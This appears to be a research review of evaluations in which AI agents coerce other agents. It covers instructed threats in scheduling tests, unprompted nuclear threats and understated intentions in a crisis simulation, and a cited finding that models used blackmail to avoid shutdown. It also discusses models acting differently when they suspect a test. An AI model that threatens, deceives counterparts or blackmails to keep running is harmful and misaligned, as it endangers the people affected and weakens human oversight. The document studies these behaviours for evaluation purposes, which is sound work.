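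Comparing models' approval rates doesn't show which ones used threats. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made threats, yet it won approval as often as Kimi K2.6, which threatened B in 98% of its runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 threatened B in nearly every run and won approval less often than Claude or Kimi.

When B approved, it never gave the threat as its reason. When it rejected a proposal after a threat, it named the coercion 80% of the time and said 77% of the time that the coercion had no bearing on its assessment. The threats may have had no effect, with B approving only when A's arguments convinced it. Or B may have given in to the threats and used A's arguments as a respectable reason to approve. People and governments sometimes use arguments this way to avoid looking weak.

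B's stated reasons can't show whether the threat or the arguments led it to approve, since an agent could give in to a threat and mention only the arguments. A better test would give B the same arguments in every run and add a threat to half of the runs at random. Any difference in approvals would then be due to the threat. The scheduling test came closer to this design by forbidding A to argue about the slots, but it also changed A's willingness to compromise.

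Some models refused to coerce B. The graders judged that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of its coercion runs. A small effect could therefore mean either that threats didn't work or that A seldom made any, so the researchers measured the effect in three ways to tell these apart.

The simplest comparison is between all the runs in which A had instructions to coerce and all the baseline runs, and it gives the 5.7 points reported above. It includes runs in which A refused, so it estimates the effect of giving these models the instruction.

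Another measure keeps only the runs in which A threatened B, made no detected false claims and did not change its proposal. The effect rises to 15.0 points, but these runs may differ in other ways from those it excludes. For example, an A that was already doing well might have had less reason to lie or change its proposal. Only about a fifth of the coercion runs in the review settings passed this filter, compared with about nine-tenths of the baseline runs.

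The researchers also compared runs by the instructions A received, to avoid choosing runs by what A did. Suppose the instruction to coerce raises approvals by 6 percentage points, but only 60% of agents given the instruction make a threat, and none make one without it. If the instruction affects approvals only through threats, it must raise them by 6/0.6 = 10 points among the runs in which A makes a threat because of it. The researchers' own estimate was 9.5 points.

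The assumption that the instruction works only through threats is doubtful here, because approvals also rose somewhat in runs where A had instructions to coerce B but did not threaten it. One likely reason is that baseline runs ended with B's first decision, while the other runs continued after a rejection, so B had more chances to approve. If the instruction caused all of this rise, the estimate falls to about 6 points.

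These measures all suggest that the instruction had some effect in the review settings, but they differ on how large it was. None shows that B approved to avoid a threatened harm, which the working definition of coercion requires.

### Do models make threats without being told to?

Smith and colleagues told A to coerce B, so they measured what models could do and would agree to do. Earlier tests gave models more choice. In 2025, Lynch and colleagues reported in *Agentic Misalignment* that leading models in fictional companies sometimes used blackmail to avoid shutdown. Those results describe models from 2025 and concern only the making of threats. Smith and colleagues point out that coercion also requires the power to cause harm.

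*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied threats in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

On each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and privately chose what they would really do, without seeing the other's choice. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw a description of each option but no number showing how aggressive it was.

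Some of the messages were plainly threats. In one game, Gemini threatened to launch nuclear weapons at GPT-5.2's cities unless GPT-5.2 immediately stopped all operations. Nobody had told Gemini to make that threat, although Payne had given it a crisis, a rival and the option of nuclear war.

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred the other side and more often provoked it. Opponents became less aggressive after only 25% of 268 actions at the nuclear level, and after 18% of actions at the level where leaders used tactical nuclear weapons.

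These figures don't give a success rate for threats, because the 268 actions range from putting forces on alert to firing weapons, and some may have come without a demand. An opponent that was about to escalate but held back because of a threat would also not count as having reduced its aggression. The figures are better evidence about compellence, where the threatener wants the other side to pull back. To measure the effect of a threat, we would also need to know how often opponents reduced their aggression when nobody had threatened them.

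No leader in any game chose any of the eight options that ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Losing leaders sometimes became less aggressive, but the mildest thing any leader did was return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

Payne suggests that training may have made models more willing to escalate than to give in, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputations. The design of the game may be another reason, because every game ended with a winner and a loser. If the models cared only about winning, they were close to pure conflict, in which threats are useless.

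Under the working definition, most of this looks more like attempted coercion and direct force than successful coercion. A leader who takes territory without asking for it has not made the other side do anything. Where an opponent did pull back after a demand, we would still have to show that the threat was the reason.

Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced on nearly three-quarters of their turns, and Gemini did so on about half. Claude's announcements were accurate for 84% of its minor actions, but before 70% of its actions in the middle of the range, it had announced something milder.

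Claude often understated what it would do, so its opponent could not take the full harm into account when deciding whether to yield. The unannounced harm might still have made Claude's later threats more frightening.

GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem in games without a deadline. It announced restraint and usually kept its word, so other models believed it and attacked. It lost all four of these games against other models, even though it had more nuclear weapons. Its credibility helped only if opponents believed it would respond to an attack.

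Payne also argues that high credibility can speed up escalation. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, and the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, but they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. This suggests that what the leaders were credible about mattered more than how credible they were, though there was only one such game for each model.

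The simulation occasionally replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that leader that this was an accident. This happened at least once in 86% of games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident replaced its less extreme choice.

Opponents saw what happened but not what the leader had meant to do, so an accident could look deliberate. Some models planned to take advantage of this. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its rival would now think it more reckless than it was, and decided to use that impression to keep the territory it had gained. Letting the rival mistake the accident for a deliberate act could make Gemini's later threats more credible, even though the accident itself was not a threat.

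### Deadlines and other changes of framing

Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without deadlines but won six of eight with them. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but in only 17% of the others. Claude won all six of its games without deadlines but only two of six with them.

An evaluator who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines might have concluded that it would not use force. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to the leader's regime, which could partly explain the change in GPT-5.2's behavior. Separating the two effects would require running the same scenario with and without a deadline.

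In the crisis games, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the level of threatening strategic nuclear strikes in 64% of games. In Smith and colleagues' office settings, two later Claude models almost never made threats, even when told to. The difference may come from training, but a model may also play a fictional head of state more aggressively than it plays an assistant managing a calendar. We can't tell from either result alone how often a Claude model will make threats.

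Instructions can also affect the results in less obvious ways. Payne described one of the two leaders to the models as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so when Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was useful, it was partly repeating that description. Still, Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of turns and Claude on 14%, while GPT-5.2 never did.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns against relying on simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma for similar reasons. Language models respond strongly to wording that has nothing to do with the structure of a game. They were probably also trained on text about the classic games, and may reproduce what it describes without being likely to behave that way elsewhere. The nuclear crises have the same problem, because a large Cold War literature describes how such crises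 unfold.

Cooperation in these games can also be misleading. A model that is bad at pursuing its goals may cooperate only because it has not noticed how it could gain by doing otherwise. The Cooperative AI Foundation worries that people will take such cooperation as a sign of safety, although a more capable agent might behave differently. In the scheduling baseline, the agents compromised in nearly every run, but they had been told to negotiate fairly, so the result doesn't show that they would seek a compromise if their principals wanted the best slot regardless of the effect on others.

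A model may also behave differently if it realises it is being tested. Smith and colleagues gave the agents neutral job titles but did not otherwise control for this. They point out that such awareness could distort the results in either direction, because a model that suspects a test might behave more safely, or more recklessly if it thinks nobody will be hurt.

The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes studying one property of an agent at a time, instead of building a whole scenario and counting how often agents cooperate. These properties include how well an agent can use threats, whether it keeps its commitments, how easily others can exploit it, and whether it looks for changes that would benefit everyone. Researchers could test each property across many tasks, so that the results depend less on any one scenario. They would then use complete scenarios to check whether agents with certain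 properties behave as predicted.

This approach would help with the scheduling results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well at resisting A's demands but badly at reaching a deal, and A's average score combines the two. An evaluator could test separately whether the model refuses threats, offers a compromise under pressure, and accepts a demand made without a threat.

### Can the graders recognise a threat?

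All these measurements require deciding which messages were threats. Smith and colleagues used another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to classify the messages, and then had 247 people check its classifications in 300 transcripts.

The people agreed with the grader 82% of the time about whether A had made a threat. When two people read the same transcript, they agreed with each other 77% of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance, and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.53 between people and the grader, and 0.39 between two people. The grader therefore did about as well as we could expect given how often people disagree, but many individual labels must be doubtful.

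Refusals were harder to recognise. When the grader marked A as having refused to try to influence B, people agreed in only 43% of cases. In some of the other cases, A had just declined a request from B. The true refusal rates may therefore be lower than reported, including the 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The grader for false claims made mistakes too. The researchers checked 104 transcripts and found that 23% of the claims it had marked as false should not have been. They removed several common kinds of error from the whole dataset, but some errors probably remain. Such errors affect the coercion results because one measure leaves out runs in which A made a false claim.

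The rules for recognising threats partly match the distinction between threats and warnings. Raters were told not to count pressure "without a harm Agent A would cause", such as a real deadline. But they did not have to consider whether A would have caused the harm anyway for its own reasons. If A told B that A's trucks would have to queue across the approach to the dock, a rater could count this as a threat, although it is a warning under the purpose test. This matters little in the scheduling test, where the only evident reason to report B was to put pressure on it. It would matter more in ordinary business, where agents have many reasons to do things that harm others.

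The grader also looked for threats in what A wrote, so it could miss cases where A punished B without saying why. When the researchers counted punishments as well as stated threats, their estimate of the effect of coercion in the review settings fell from 9.5 to 8.5 points.

None of these experiments tested a borderline case like A's message about withholding its forecasts. The agents in the scheduling test could not pay each other, so the test could not show whether a model would rather buy a slot than use a threat to get it. The researchers also did not vary what B was entitled to.

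Smith and colleagues describe "How LLMs distinguish threats from offers", by Karbing, Torr and Hammond, as a study of how models reason about threats and offers, rather than how well models use them. They list the paper as forthcoming in 2026, so its results were not yet public when they wrote.

The forecasts would make a good test for such a study. A researcher could give a model the same message several times, changing only whether A had usually shared its forecasts and whether a contract required A to share them. If the model labeled the message a threat whenever A had usually shared them, with or without a contract, its answers would depend on what B could expect. If its answers changed only with the contract, they would depend on what B had a right to.
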